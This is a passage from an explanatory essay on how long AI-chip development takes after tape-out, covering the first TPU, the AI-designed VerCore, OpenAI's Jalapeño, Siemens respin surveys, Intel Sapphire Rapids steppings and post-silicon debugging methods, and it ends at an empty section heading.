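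Google also gave up some efficiency to meet the schedule. The team left out many power-saving features, and at 10% load the TPU drew 88% of its full-load power. The team also left out circuits for skipping multiplications by zero. Google could accept these losses because the chip was still about 15 to 30 times faster than the CPU and GPU. A company whose rivals already have specialised AI chips can accept fewer such compromises.

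Some of the work was done after deployment. The designers gave the chip 24 MiB of main on-chip memory, partly to keep the compiler, which translates programs into the chip's instructions, simple. The TPU used all of it for the first 18 months. After the storage allocator was improved, the largest of the six applications needed only 14 MiB.

### How much of the time came after tape-out

Google has not published the tape-out date, so the time spent on fabrication and testing can only be estimated. According to Semiconductor Engineering, 28-nanometre chips had 40 to 50 mask layers. At 0.8 days per layer, the pace of the best factories Leachman studied, 40 layers take 32 days. At 1.5 days, the slow end of his average range, 50 layers take 75 days. The table adds the other steps, in weeks.

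| Step | Fast estimate | Slow estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First masks | 1 | 2 |
| First wafers | 5 | 11 |
| Packaging the samples | 1 | 4 |
| Bring-up and validation | 6 | 13 |
| Packaging production chips, building cards and installing them | 4 | 8 |
| Total after tape-out | 17 | 38 |
| Left for design, out of 65 weeks | 48 | 27 |

The figures for masks and wafers are based on published ranges, but the rest involve more guesswork. Six weeks of testing would allow one week to get the chip to start and five to add its features back. Thirteen weeks is about as long as OpenAI had spent on Jalapeño's bring-up when it published its first measurements.

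Both columns assume that Google ordered production wafers before testing was complete, at the risk of having to scrap them. If it waited, the wafers would have taken another 5 to 11 weeks. In the slow case, that would leave only 16 weeks to design and verify a new kind of chip, which is hard to believe.

Fabrication, testing and installation therefore probably took four to nine of the 15 months, and six is a reasonable central guess. Instant design would have left only those months, making the project 1.7 to 3.8 times as fast.

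Accounts of the project also repeat a remark by Norman Jouppi, the chip's senior architect, that it shipped without a mask change. The 2017 paper does not mention mask changes, so this claim rests mainly on his word. The schedule is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. New masks, wafers and packaged samples would have taken 17 weeks in the slow case, leaving only 10 for design, and 7 weeks in the fast case, leaving 41, which is enough for a simple chip. A metal-only respin, which changes the wiring and keeps the transistors, would have fitted more easily.

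### A processor designed in 12 hours

AI agents can now do the work before tape-out much faster, at least for a small processor. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent that their company, Verkor, built on general-purpose AI models. They gave it a 219-word list of requirements for a simple processor core using RISC-V, an open instruction set. In twelve hours, without human help, it produced several versions of the core, called VerCore, each with a complete layout.

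The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, and then wrote the RTL code with tests for each part. It ran programs on the simulated processor and compared the results with those from Spike, a standard software model of RISC-V. In one test, a register received the wrong value. The agent searched the recorded signals and found that the processor was executing an instruction that a jump should have cancelled.

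Once the programs ran correctly, the agent generated the layout and revised the RTL wherever signals arrived too late. The best version reached 1.48 GHz, below the 1.6 GHz Verkor had asked for. It scored about the same as a 2011 Intel Celeron on a standard benchmark.

All of these results come from simulation. Verkor used ASAP7, a research kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but does not match any factory's production line. The agent would have to redo the layout with a foundry's own kit before that foundry could manufacture VerCore. James, writing for Tom's Hardware, confirms that no physical chip exists, so VerCore has no tape-out date.

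The core is also tiny, at about 0.003 square millimetres without its caches. Jalapeño's main die is roughly 800 square millimetres, more than 250,000 times the area and about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Design effort does not grow in proportion to area, because much of a large AI chip consists of repeated blocks, but the time an agent would need to design Jalapeño still can't be estimated from the 12 hours.

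Krishna and colleagues cite Amdahl's law as a reason to automate every step of chip design, but their agent's work ends with the layout file. If a manufacturable version took 12 hours to design and six months to come back as a finished chip, design would account for about 0.3% of the total time, and an agent ten times faster would save about 11 hours.

At least one AI-designed chip has been made in silicon, contrary to James's further claim that none has. Halfacree reports in *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design* that an earlier Chinese project designed a processor in five hours, had it manufactured, and tested it in a small computer capable of running Linux. It performed about as well as Intel's i486, a chip from around 1990. Automatically designed processors can therefore work in silicon, at least when they are simple.

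Larger processors are harder to get right. *QiMeng* (2025), a paper from a Chinese project on fully automated processor design, lists guaranteed correctness among four main challenges. It gives the example of Intel's Pentium 4, which needed 99.9999999999% accuracy in functional verification.

### Jalapeño after tape-out

OpenAI's chip is much better evidence about advanced designs because it has been fabricated and most of its dates are public. People led the design work, and AI did part of it. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how AI explored possible implementations, shortened verification loops and improved the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that AI reduced the area of the matrix engine, which does most of the calculation, by 10%.

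In their account, published on 25 August 2026, nine months after the November tape-out, they wrote that OpenAI had had only three months of bring-up on actual chips. The first chips must therefore have arrived around late May, six months after tape-out. This matches the estimate TechNode reported before the chip existed, so faster design does not seem to have shortened the wait for first silicon.

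By 24 June, about a month after the chips arrived, OpenAI had them running an AI model at the frequency and power it planned for production. By August it had tested the chips on three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's lab and confirmed that the models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia chips. They also noted that the Nvidia systems were from the older Blackwell generation, though Jalapeño also beat early results from its successor, Rubin, on power efficiency.

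| | First TPU | VerCore | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Late 2013 | Early 2026 or before | Mid-2024 for hiring, early 2025 for design |
| Design time | About 6 to 11 months (estimate) | 12 hours | 9 months |
| Tape-out | Not published | None | November 2025 |
| First silicon | Not published | None | About May 2026 |
| Testing | Google's own applications in its data centres | Simulation only | AI models on chips in the lab |
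| First deployment | Early 2015 | None | Planned for end of 2026 |

Jalapeño's 13 months from tape-out to planned deployment are almost as long as the whole TPU project. The manufacturing process explains some of the difference. TSMC makes the main die on a 3-nanometre process, which probably needs about 80 mask layers. That many layers would take an average factory 80 to 120 days, compared with 40 to 75 days for the TPU. Jalapeño's package also combines several pieces of silicon with stacks of fast memory, and Shan and colleagues say the November tape-out covered this whole assembly.

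OpenAI also had to develop much more than a card. Each of its systems fills two racks, one with 128 Jalapeño chips and the other with the servers that control them. Together the racks draw about 160 kilowatts, while four TPUs and their server drew less than one kilowatt.

A second version, the B0 stepping, was already in the factory in August. It should do about 25% more work per watt than the first, A0, and has better circuits for recording what happens inside the chip. Shan and colleagues think experience with A0 probably guided those changes. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports a plan to raise the clock speed from 1.70 to 1.80 GHz, but does not say whether this depends on B0. If the wafers take four months, B0 should leave the factory by the end of the year. OpenAI has not reported a serious fault in A0, so a respin does not necessarily mean the first chips failed.

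OpenAI's work on later generations of its chip overlaps with work on the first. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), the second generation was deep in development by August and plans for a third were taking shape.

### Which later steps a design can shorten

Design tools still affect development time after tape-out. They cannot make a factory process wafers faster, but the design determines how many steps each wafer needs, how likely the chip is to need a respin, and how much work engineers must do in the lab.

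Removing five wiring layers from a chip would save about a week on every pass through the factory. Tools that route the wires more compactly could make this possible, though the choice of process determines most of the layers. A company that wants a much shorter fabrication cycle has to accept an older process, as Google did.

Catching faults before tape-out saves much more time, because it can prevent a respin. An agent like Verkor's can write and run tests around the clock, but the tests take machine time. Krishna and colleagues describe simulation as slow and expensive, and recordings of a chip's signals can reach hundreds of gigabytes. A faster agent still has to wait for its simulations to finish, so better AI alone does not remove every delay, even before tape-out.

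Reusing blocks reduces the number of places where a fault can go unnoticed. A memory interface that already works in other chips needs less testing than a new one, which is presumably one reason Google stayed with DDR3. Jalapeño's designers built in redundancy so that OpenAI can switch off some defective cores and memory channels and still use the chip. This should increase the number of usable chips while the factory is still improving its yield.

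AI has already had a visible effect on software. OpenAI's engineers have a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5%, so they can test ideas without waiting for time on a real chip. Jalapeño needs new low-level code for each family of models, and OpenAI says its coding agent helped the team get three models outside the original plan running at high performance within two months. For some parts of one model, the AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks.

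Flexible software matters because designers have to finish a chip long before they know what it will run. Jouppi told Google Cloud that when his team designed the second TPU, it did not know what models would look like in two to eight years, so it gave up the last 10 to 20% of optimisation to keep the chip adaptable. If AI can quickly write good code for new models, a chip can stay useful for longer, and its owner has less need to wait for the next one.

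In the 29-month example, avoiding the respin cuts the 14 months after tape-out to nine. If the chip had 45 layers and each took 1.5 days, it would spend 2.2 months in the factory instead of four, cutting the nine months to 7.2. If AI also halved the four months of bring-up and validation, about five months would remain, close to the fast estimate for the TPU. Rapidus's 50-day wafers alone would cut the original 14 months only to 9.3.

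Few AI companies could make all of these savings. OpenAI has too little electrical power for its data centres, according to Shan and colleagues, so it can hardly accept the lower efficiency of an older process. It could still avoid a respin and test faster, which would cut the 14 months to seven. That figure assumes that testing time can be halved, which is optimistic because the stress tests have a fixed length.

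Design choices help less with mass production. Shan and colleagues consider Jalapeño's software proven and expect most of the remaining difficulties to come from making enough chips and running them reliably in data centres. They expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year, about two years after tape-out.

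## How often chips need another pass: the 2024 and 2026 industry surveys

Avoiding a respin saves five months in the 29-month example, but few real projects avoid one. The best-known figures come from a survey by Siemens EDA, a large supplier of chip design software, and the market research firm Wilson Research Group. In 2026, 5% of the participants who worked on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning their design reached production without a respin. The share was 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*.

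### Twenty years of results

Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on IC/ASICs, which are chips with permanent circuits, and 284 worked on FPGAs. Engineers can correct an FPGA by reprogramming it, so only the IC/ASIC group can answer a question about respins, and 5 percent of that group is 16 people.

The older rates come from Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* for 2010 to 2020 and Siemens' *Part 12* for 2022. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports the share of projects that were late in 2024, as given by Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens EDA.

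| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30–33%, except 26% in 2018 | About two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | "Most" |

Chance alone can't explain the latest drop. If the 320 participants were a random sample, the true rate for 2026 would probably lie between 3% and 7%, well below 14.4%. It is harder to tell whether they resemble a random sample.

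Knowing how many respins each project needed would be more useful. Siemens publishes the full distribution in its *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas*, which only registered members can open. In public, Foster says only that the overwhelming majority reported multiple spins. A spin is any pass through the factory, including the first, so a project with multiple spins could have needed one respin or four.

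Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a competitor of Siemens, gave a hint about 2024 when he told Semiconductor Engineering that 50% "do a second round". If he meant that half of all projects reached production on their second pass, about 36% needed a third pass or more.

### Why chips fail

Logic and functional errors, where a circuit does something its designers did not intend, remain a major cause of respins. For 2026, Foster also lists firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip), safety, security, power, clocking and timing as causes. He has not published percentages, which would add up to more than 100% because one respin often has several causes.

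Respins due to analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as those from a sensor, jumped in 2020 and were still common in the 2022 results. Foster checked whether the newest manufacturing processes were the cause, but chips at 7 nanometres or below made up only about 16% of the cases. These respins were most common among small chips, affecting nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates.

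Clarke reported in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that by 2024 the share of respins involving logic errors was stable or falling, while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were becoming more common. Better logic checking would prevent only some of these problems.

Many logic errors begin with the specification, the document that describes what the chip should do. Schirrmeister attributed 70% of respins to design errors that followed from changes in the specification. That figure may combine two categories, because Foster's account of the 2022 results separates design errors from specification problems. Either way, engineers sometimes build and test the chip they intended, but the specification they followed was wrong.

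Foster attributes the decline mainly to a new kind of complexity, with chips containing more software and more interactions between parts that separate teams design. Size alone explains little of it. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) reported that smaller designs were less likely to achieve first-silicon success, despite the common assumption that larger designs contain more bugs, and Siemens (2017) found the same pattern in the 2016 survey. Perhaps companies that design large chips put more experienced teams on them.

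Inexperience may also account for part of the recent fall. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster says the decline is especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Many of them underestimate verification, and some bring the software habit of releasing early and patching later. OpenAI is one of these newcomers, though it hired people who had designed chips elsewhere.

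Teams are also attempting more chips. Matt Graham of Cadence, another design software company, described customers who had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Such a company might accept more respins per chip and still release more products.

Foster cautions that the 2026 study does not establish that processors, AI acceleration, safety, security or any other single factor lowers first-silicon success. The survey could hardly establish this for processors, because Siemens reports that 97% of chip projects contain at least one, which leaves about ten projects without one for comparison.

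### How far to trust the 5%

The biggest problem with the long-term trend is that Siemens changed how it found participants. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, a Siemens paper, explains that until 2022 they came from industry lists, including the membership of its own training site. From 2024 a sample provider recruited them and checked their experience. The new participants seem to include more people responsible for whole systems, who may count respins differently from verification engineers. Part of the fall from 24% to 14.4% could therefore come from asking different people.

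Siemens' documents give conflicting accounts of where the 2024 sample came from. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, which presents the 2024 results, says the sample came from several purchased industry lists. The methodology paper is probably the better guide because it was written later to explain the change, but the conflict is another reason not to rely on the comparison between 2022 and 2024.

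The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is stronger because Siemens recruited participants the same way both times. But many participants in 2024 skipped certain questions, while in 2026 no question had more than about 10% of answers missing. The mix of projects also changed. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that more participants now work on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which may need more respins than simpler chips.

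But a change in the mix of projects is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Suppose accelerator-class projects never succeed at the first attempt and other projects' success rate stayed the same. The share of those other projects would have had to shrink by about two-thirds in two years, for example from 75% of the sample to 26%, to bring the average from 14.4% to 5%. If some accelerator projects do succeed at the first attempt, the shift would have had to be even larger.

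The answers also rely on the memories of individual engineers and managers, some of whom may work on the same chip. In the survey's AI section, participants described their most important current design. If they answered the respin question about the same design, the results over-represent ambitious projects.

Companies also plan some respins from the start. Schirrmeister said some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. A company may want early chips for software development and always intend to improve the design before selling it. Such a project counts as a failure by the survey's measure even if everything went to plan.

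Planned respins cannot explain the FPGA results, though, because FPGA teams have no new masks to pay for and no respins to plan. In 2026, 98% of FPGA participants who answered said that at least one significant bug had escaped into production, compared with 78% of projects in 2016. The change in recruitment affects this comparison too, but the FPGA results make a real decline in design quality more plausible.

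Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Foster's article on system companies ends by recommending one of its products. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* quotes a Siemens executive on the falling rate, then describes the company's new AI tools for the problem. In Siemens' favour, it left its sales teams' customer list out of the 2024 sample, hired an outside firm to run the survey, and published the weaknesses discussed here.

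A large majority of chip projects seem to need at least one respin, since even in the older surveys the share was about 70%. The recent decline is probably real, but the true rate for all chips could well be higher than 5%.

### What respins add to the schedule

Fortunately, the exact rate matters less for forecasts than the headlines suggest. Let P₁ be the share of projects that need at least one respin, P₂ the share that need at least two, and so on. If each respin takes five months, as in the 29-month example, then

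expected delay = 5 × (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …) months

The surveys measure only P₁, the probability that a chip needs at least one respin. If P₁ is 95%, the expected delay is at least 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 months. At the 2024 rate it is at least 5 × 0.856 = 4.28 months, and at the historical first-pass success rate of 30% it is at least 3.5 months. The fall in first-pass success from 14.4% to 5% therefore adds only about two weeks to the minimum. Even if every chip needed a respin, the first respin would add no more than five months to the expected delay.

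The later terms have no such limit. The next table assumes that after every respin, the same share of projects needs another. These shares are invented.

| Chance that a respin leads to another | Delay at 30% first-silicon success | Delay at 14.4% | Delay at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5 months | 4.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 25% | 4.7 months | 5.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months | 8.6 months | 9.5 months |

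At 5% first-silicon success, raising the chance of another respin from 25% to 50% adds 3.2 months, more than the fall in first-silicon success from 30% to 5% adds in any row. A company whose first chips always fail but whose second chips always work would have an average delay of five months. That is less than the delay for a company with 30% first-silicon success and a 50% chance of needing another respin after each one.

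The success rates for first silicon and for the second pass can move in opposite directions. Siemens (2016) reported that first-silicon success was holding steady while second-pass success was getting worse, and its 2018 survey found the reverse. First-silicon success was 33% in 2016 and 26% in 2018. Suppose that half of the projects needing a respin in 2016 needed a second one, that only a quarter did in 2018, and that none needed a third in either year. The average delay would then have fallen from 5.0 months to 4.6, even though a smaller share of projects succeeded on first silicon.

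Repeated respins also reduce the value of faster design. Instant design would make the example project 2.07 times as fast with one respin, but only 1.79 times as fast with two and 1.52 times as fast with four. With four respins, the project would spend 29 months after tape-out, as long as the original example takes from start to finish.

Five months is only an estimated average for a respin. A metal-only respin takes less time, and hot lots can speed up any respin. A company may also sell the first version while the factory makes a better one, so the respin delays only the improvement. But the five months include little time for finding the fault in the laboratory, which can take months.

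### Whether AI will reduce respins

In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of all participants said they used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across their verification work, according to Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification*. They used it mostly for debugging, writing tests and measuring coverage (how much of a design's behaviour the tests have exercised). The benefits they reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging.

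The 5% doesn't mean that AI is no help. Siemens defined AI broadly enough to include older machine-learning and optimisation methods, and first asked about adoption in 2026, so there is no trend to compare with the respin figures. A chip on the 29-month schedule that reached production in mid-2026 would have begun design in early 2024 and taped out in spring 2025, too early for the AI agents of late 2026 to have played a part.

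The survey also cannot show whether thorough use of AI prevents respins. If 9% of the 320 chip participants had broadly integrated AI, that would be about 29 people. At a rate of 5%, one or two of them would report first-silicon success. Even if AI had doubled that rate, the difference would be too small to detect.

AI could reduce respins because design teams stop testing when they run out of time, and AI reduces the work involved in testing. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, said his engineers regularly find missed errors in their first two or three weeks on a project. An agent like Verkor's could do similar work on every block. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys plans to make a commercial platform with seven specialised agents generally available by the end of the year. Clarke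 also notes that projects using formal verification, or mathematical proof, had fewer respins in the 2024 survey. This may be because careful teams are more likely to use it, but if the method itself helps, AI should reduce respins by letting more teams use it.

Faster testing hardware also helps. Siemens (2026) announced that Nvidia had used Siemens equipment to run trillions of cycles of a chip design within days, before first silicon. That is a very large number for a test before tape-out, but a real chip running at one billion cycles a second completes a trillion in under 17 minutes. These tests would probably still miss a fault that appears once in a week of normal operation.

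Foster's description of recent failures is a reason to expect less from AI. A product can fail because of how its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block of the chip is correct, every formal proof passes and software boots in emulation. Sometimes the cause is a wrong assumption that nobody wrote down. An AI agent can't test a requirement it doesn't know about, and if it writes both the design and the tests from the same misreading of the specification, the tests will pass. Verkor avoided part of this problem by comparing its processor with an independent software model. For a new AI accelerator, someone often has to build such a model first.

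Companies may also use the gains from AI to take on harder designs. This seems to have happened with earlier tools between 2010 and 2020, when verification tools improved a great deal but first-silicon success stayed near 30% because designs grew at the same time. OpenAI used AI to save time instead. Roach (2026) reports in *This is how AI should be used* that the company halved the typical development time.

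AI will probably find many more logic errors before tape-out, but first-silicon success may not recover much, because companies will attempt harder chips and some will still plan respins. Getting the second version right may save more time. Suppose first-silicon success is 5% and half of all respins lead to another. If better verification restored first-silicon success to its historical 30%, the average delay would fall from 9.5 months to 7. If AI instead helped engineers find all the important faults in the first chips, so that only a quarter of respins led to another, the delay would fall to 6.3 months, even with first-silicon success still at 5%. Achieving both would reduce it to 4.7 months.

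## Intel Sapphire Rapids: bring-up, debugging and repeated steppings

Intel needed far more than two versions to get its Sapphire Rapids server processor right. It sent the finished design to the factory (tape-out) in December 2019 and launched the product in January 2023, 37 months later. In the 29-month example, the stage after tape-out takes only 14 months, including a respin. Manufacturing problems caused some of Intel's delay, but much of it came from finding faults in the chips and waiting for corrected ones.

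### From tape-out to launch

Sapphire Rapids began in 2015, according to *Chipping away at Sapphire Rapids*, Clark's New York Times report based on interviews with Intel executives. Intel had decided to build a processor from four chips in one package, which it had not done before. Each chip had 15 cores, the units that run programs. According to SDxCentral (2021), the product was also Intel's first to support DDR5 memory, high-bandwidth memory and two new types of connection to other devices, so the engineers had a lot of untried circuitry to test.

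The table combines Clark's account with reports from the time. The original target comes from AIwire (2019), the first delay from The Stack and CRN's *Intel Delays Sapphire Rapids Xeon CPU Production To Q1 2022*, the second from Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Sapphire Rapids Delayed Yet Again*, and the launch from Intel (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2019 | Intel executive describes Sapphire Rapids as a 2021 product |
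| December 2019 | Tape-out, which Intel calls tape-in |
| Early 2020 | First sample chips arrive |
| April 2021 | Intel expects production around the end of the year |
| June 2021 | Intel moves production to the first quarter of 2022 and higher volumes to the second |
| First quarter of 2022 | First models pass qualification and ship to selected customers |
| June 2022 | Intel postpones high volumes to later in the year |
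| 10 January 2023 | Launch |

Intel had scheduled the release for the fourth quarter of 2021 on its roadmap, so by that measure the chip was just over a year late. Clark says it was nearly two years late. The project's chief engineer told him that Intel had designed Sapphire Rapids to compete with AMD's Milan processor, which came out in March 2021. Data Center Knowledge's *Intel Launches Sapphire Rapids After 4 Delays* (2023) counts four postponements after the late-2021 target.

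Intel attributed the June 2021 delay to the chip's many new features, which needed more validation. By October, Sandra Rivera, the head of the data centre business, was holding a status meeting every Monday at 7 a.m. The team was ready to ship when it found another flaw in May 2022. Rivera told Clark only that the flaw affected performance. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Talks Sapphire Rapids Respin, Granite Rapids Power-On, AWS Deal* reported a security vulnerability that Intel had to fix in hardware, and quoted the chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, confirming another stepping. Both accounts could be true if a software fix would have slowed the chip too much.

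Debugging accounts for only part of the 37 months. Clark mentions manufacturing delays, and the first samples arrived just as the pandemic closed offices. AleksandarK reports in *Yields of Intel Sapphire Rapids Processors Are Low* that the research firm TrendForce estimated that too few of the medium-sized dies worked. That would have held back mass production even if the design had been perfect.

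Other Intel chips got through this phase much faster. Gelsinger and Zinsner (2022), in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, said Blockscale, a specialised chip for blockchain calculations, went from tape-in to shipping in less than a year. The Pentium 4, then a new and complicated general-purpose processor, took 11 months from tape-out to launch in 2000. If Sapphire Rapids had matched that time, Intel would have saved 26 months. To save as much time in design, which had taken four to five years, Intel would have had to design the chip twice as fast.

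### 500 entries and 12 steppings

The best-known figures about the project come from a leak reported by the German hardware site Igor's Lab in the summer of 2022. The site said that Intel's confidential documents listed almost 500 problems and that the chip was on its twelfth stepping. It listed the steppings as A0, A1, B0, C0, C1, C2, D0, E0, E2, E3, E4 and E5. In 2023 Tom's Hardware still called the 12 steppings a rumour. The list is specific enough to be plausible, and Gelsinger's remark and Clark's account both confirm that there were several. The leak also gave a launch window of February to early March 2023, but Intel launched the chip in January.

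Sapphire Rapids probably had well under 500 separate design faults, unless Intel kept many out of the documents it shared with customers. TechRadar's *Intel Xeon Sapphire Rapids suffers umpteenth delay* reported the 500 entries as almost 500 distinct bugs, but Igor's Lab described them as "NDA sights", which probably means sightings that Intel shared with customers under non-disclosure agreements. Mishra and colleagues explain that a failed test is first a pre-sighting, then a sighting once engineers can reproduce it, and a bug once they have a plan for dealing with it. One design error can cause more than one sighting, because it can crash the system in one test and freeze it in another, and some failures come from the debugging software.

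Twelve steppings mean 11 respins. At five months each, as in the 29-month example, they would have taken 55 months, but Intel completed them in the 32 months between tape-out and the leak. It must have made them faster, overlapped them, or both. By a common convention, a new letter in a stepping's name means that the transistor layers changed, and a new number means that only the wiring did. If Intel followed it, four of the respins were full and seven were metal-only, which take less time. Clark says new test chips typically take more than a month, and Intel can give them priority because it runs its own factories.

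### Waking up a new processor

Bring-up follows a fixed order because each step depends on the ones before it. Engineers start with the power supply. They mount the chip on a debug board that lets them control each voltage separately. After checking for short circuits, they raise the voltages in the right sequence while watching the current. Then they start the clocks. A crystal on the board supplies a slow, steady signal, and circuits on the chip multiply its frequency to the billions of cycles per second the cores need.

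Next they try to get debug access, usually through a port with a few pins. If the port responds, they can read the chip's identity, change its settings and inspect some of its internal state. They then release one core from reset and let it run its first instructions from a small memory on the board. A failure at this point could come from the core, the clock, the firmware or a bad solder joint.

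A core can run short programs from its own cache, but an operating system needs main memory. Signals to modern memory chips are so fast that tiny differences in wire length matter, so the firmware has to try many timing settings until data arrives intact. Engineers also have to get the links to other devices working and, in Sapphire Rapids, the links between the four chips. Clark reports that the cores were communicating with one another soon after the samples arrived, although more work remained than Intel expected.

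Once memory works, the team boots an operating system, often a stripped-down one with extra tools for recording what the hardware does. The team can then run long tests, including random sequences of instructions that no human would think of writing. Other tests combine extremes of the operating range, such as high temperature with low voltage. Engineers plot which combinations of voltage and frequency pass, and the shape of the failing region helps them tell a slow circuit from a logic error.

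### Why some faults appear only on silicon

Companies try to find faults before tape-out, but their models of the chip run very slowly. In *Pre-Silicon Validation of Pentium CPU*, Koe, Nayak and colleagues put software simulation of the original Pentium in the early 1990s at tens of clock cycles per second. A hardware prototype could reach millions of cycles per second, but building it took about as much effort as designing the processor. Simulating a whole chip is still slow because chips have grown as the computers that simulate them have become faster.

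The next table shows the average time to reach a fault that occurs at random once in a trillion cycles, and one that occurs once in a thousand trillion. It assumes that simulation runs at 10 cycles per second, an emulator at one million and the chip at two billion.

| Platform | One fault per trillion cycles | One fault per thousand trillion cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One simulation | 3,200 years | 3.2 million years |
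| One emulator | 12 days | 32 years |
| One chip | 8 minutes | 6 days |
| 100 chips | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |

Estimates of how much slower RTL simulation is than silicon vary a lot. Mishra and colleagues give a factor of a billion, but they also say that simulating one second takes days or weeks, which implies a factor closer to a million. More computers cannot close either gap. Before taping out the Pentium 4, Intel used several thousand machines to simulate about 240 billion cycles, which the finished chip could run in under three minutes at 1.5 GHz.

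If a fault occurs at random once in N cycles on average, the probability of seeing it at least once in n cycles is

P = 1 − e^(−n/N)

Ten emulators running nonstop for three months complete about 80 trillion cycles, which gives them about a 7.5% chance of catching the rarer fault in the table. A hundred chips in a laboratory run 17,000 trillion cycles in a day and would almost certainly catch it. The fault matters despite its rarity because it would occur every five seconds somewhere in a fleet of 100,000 processors.

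The usual models leave out some faults, which Singh, Barrett and Mitra (2017) call electrical bugs in *E-QED*. For example, one wire can disturb the signal on its neighbour, or a sudden rise in activity can lower the supply voltage so that a circuit switches too late. Such a bug may appear only when the chip is hot, or only on chips whose transistors came out slightly slow. Checks before tape-out estimate some of these effects, but logic simulation generally cannot reveal them, however long it runs.

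### Why finding the cause is slow

Silicon is fast, but engineers can see very little of what happens inside it. In an RTL simulation they can look at any signal. In an emulator they can follow hundreds or thousands, and changing the selection takes hours. On a real chip they can follow only about a hundred at a time, and only those the designers connected to an observation point before tape-out. If the signal they need wasn't connected, adding it requires a respin.

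Designers therefore build instruments into the chip. A scan chain connects the chip's flip-flops, which each store one bit, in a long line. When a test fails, engineers stop the clock and shift the stored bits out, which shows much of the chip's state at a single moment. A trace buffer is a small memory that continuously records a few chosen signals. Mishra and colleagues describe a typical one that holds 128 signals for 2,048 cycles. Software can work out some of the missing signals from the recorded ones. For example, if the output of an AND gate is 1, all its inputs must be 1. In a small circuit in the tutorial, 10 recorded values were enough to recover 16 more.

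Mishra and colleagues estimate that validation circuits take up 20% or more of the area in some chips. These circuits can also conflict with other features. A block that switches itself off to save power may cut the path that carries another block's signals to the trace buffer, and a debug port that reveals everything would also reveal secret encryption keys.

The main difficulty is the delay between an error and its visible effect. *Logic Bug Detection and Localization Using Symbolic Quick Error Detection* (Singh, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a case based on a real commercial chip. When one core wrote to two neighbouring places in its cache within two cycles, the next message to that cache arrived five cycles late. The message was meant to mark a stored value as out of date, so the core read the old value during the delay. Millions of cycles later, the core used that value to decide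 which core could access some shared data, and the system froze.

At two billion cycles per second, a buffer that holds 2,048 cycles covers about a millionth of a second. Some errors take a billion cycles, or half a second, to cause a failure. By then, new data has overwritten the buffer hundreds of thousands of times, and the record of the original error is lost.

Engineers could run the test again and stop it earlier, but it may not fail the second time, because network traffic may arrive at a different moment, the cores may take turns in a different order, or the chip may be a few degrees cooler. IBM gave its POWER8 server processor a mode in which every run of a test produces the same result on each cycle. The team could then repeat a failure, record a different part of it each time, and join the pieces into a longer trace.

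POWER8 is also one of the few processors with published debugging times. Mishra and colleagues report how many days passed between the first appearance of a bug in the laboratory and the discovery of its cause:

| Severity | Average | 90% took no more than |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 days | 22 days |
| Medium | 10.1 days | 20 days |
| High | 6.0 days | 12 days |

The most serious bugs took the least time. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to experienced engineers who recognised them early and prioritised them. IBM considered this bring-up very successful, so ten days is probably optimistic for a troubled project.

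### Catching errors sooner

Quick Error Detection (QED) changes the tests so that errors show up almost at once. Software divides the registers and memory in two and runs every instruction twice, once in each half. At short intervals it compares the results, which should be identical. In the frozen system, such a check could catch the old value soon after the core read it, instead of millions of cycles later. QED tests typically expose an error within 1,000 cycles, which is short enough for a trace buffer to cover.

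Singh, Lin and colleagues combined this idea with formal analysis. Their program searches the RTL code for the shortest sequence of instructions that would make the two copies differ. They tried it on the OpenSPARC T2, a 500-million-transistor processor with a public design. For the frozen system, the program took 2.5 hours to find a three-instruction sequence that triggers the bug. It took under seven hours to find each of the other bugs they tested, whereas they estimate that engineers usually need days or weeks, and sometimes months.

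Because electrical bugs are not in the RTL code, E-QED needs extra hardware. Small circuits at the borders between blocks compress recent signals into short signatures. After a failure, a program checks whether each block could have produced its signatures while behaving correctly. If a block could not, the error arose there. Further analysis narrowed the source down to an average of 18 flip-flops out of about a million, in nine hours. The extra circuits took up about 2.5% of the chip. Reducing them to 1.5% roughly tripled the number of candidate flip-flops.

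Both results come from bugs that the researchers inserted into a model of the processor, not from debugging failing silicon in a laboratory. They took their figures for manual work from publications about other chips. Today's server processors have tens of billions of transistors, and formal tools work less well on larger designs, so the time savings on a chip like Sapphire Rapids could be smaller.

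### What can run in parallel

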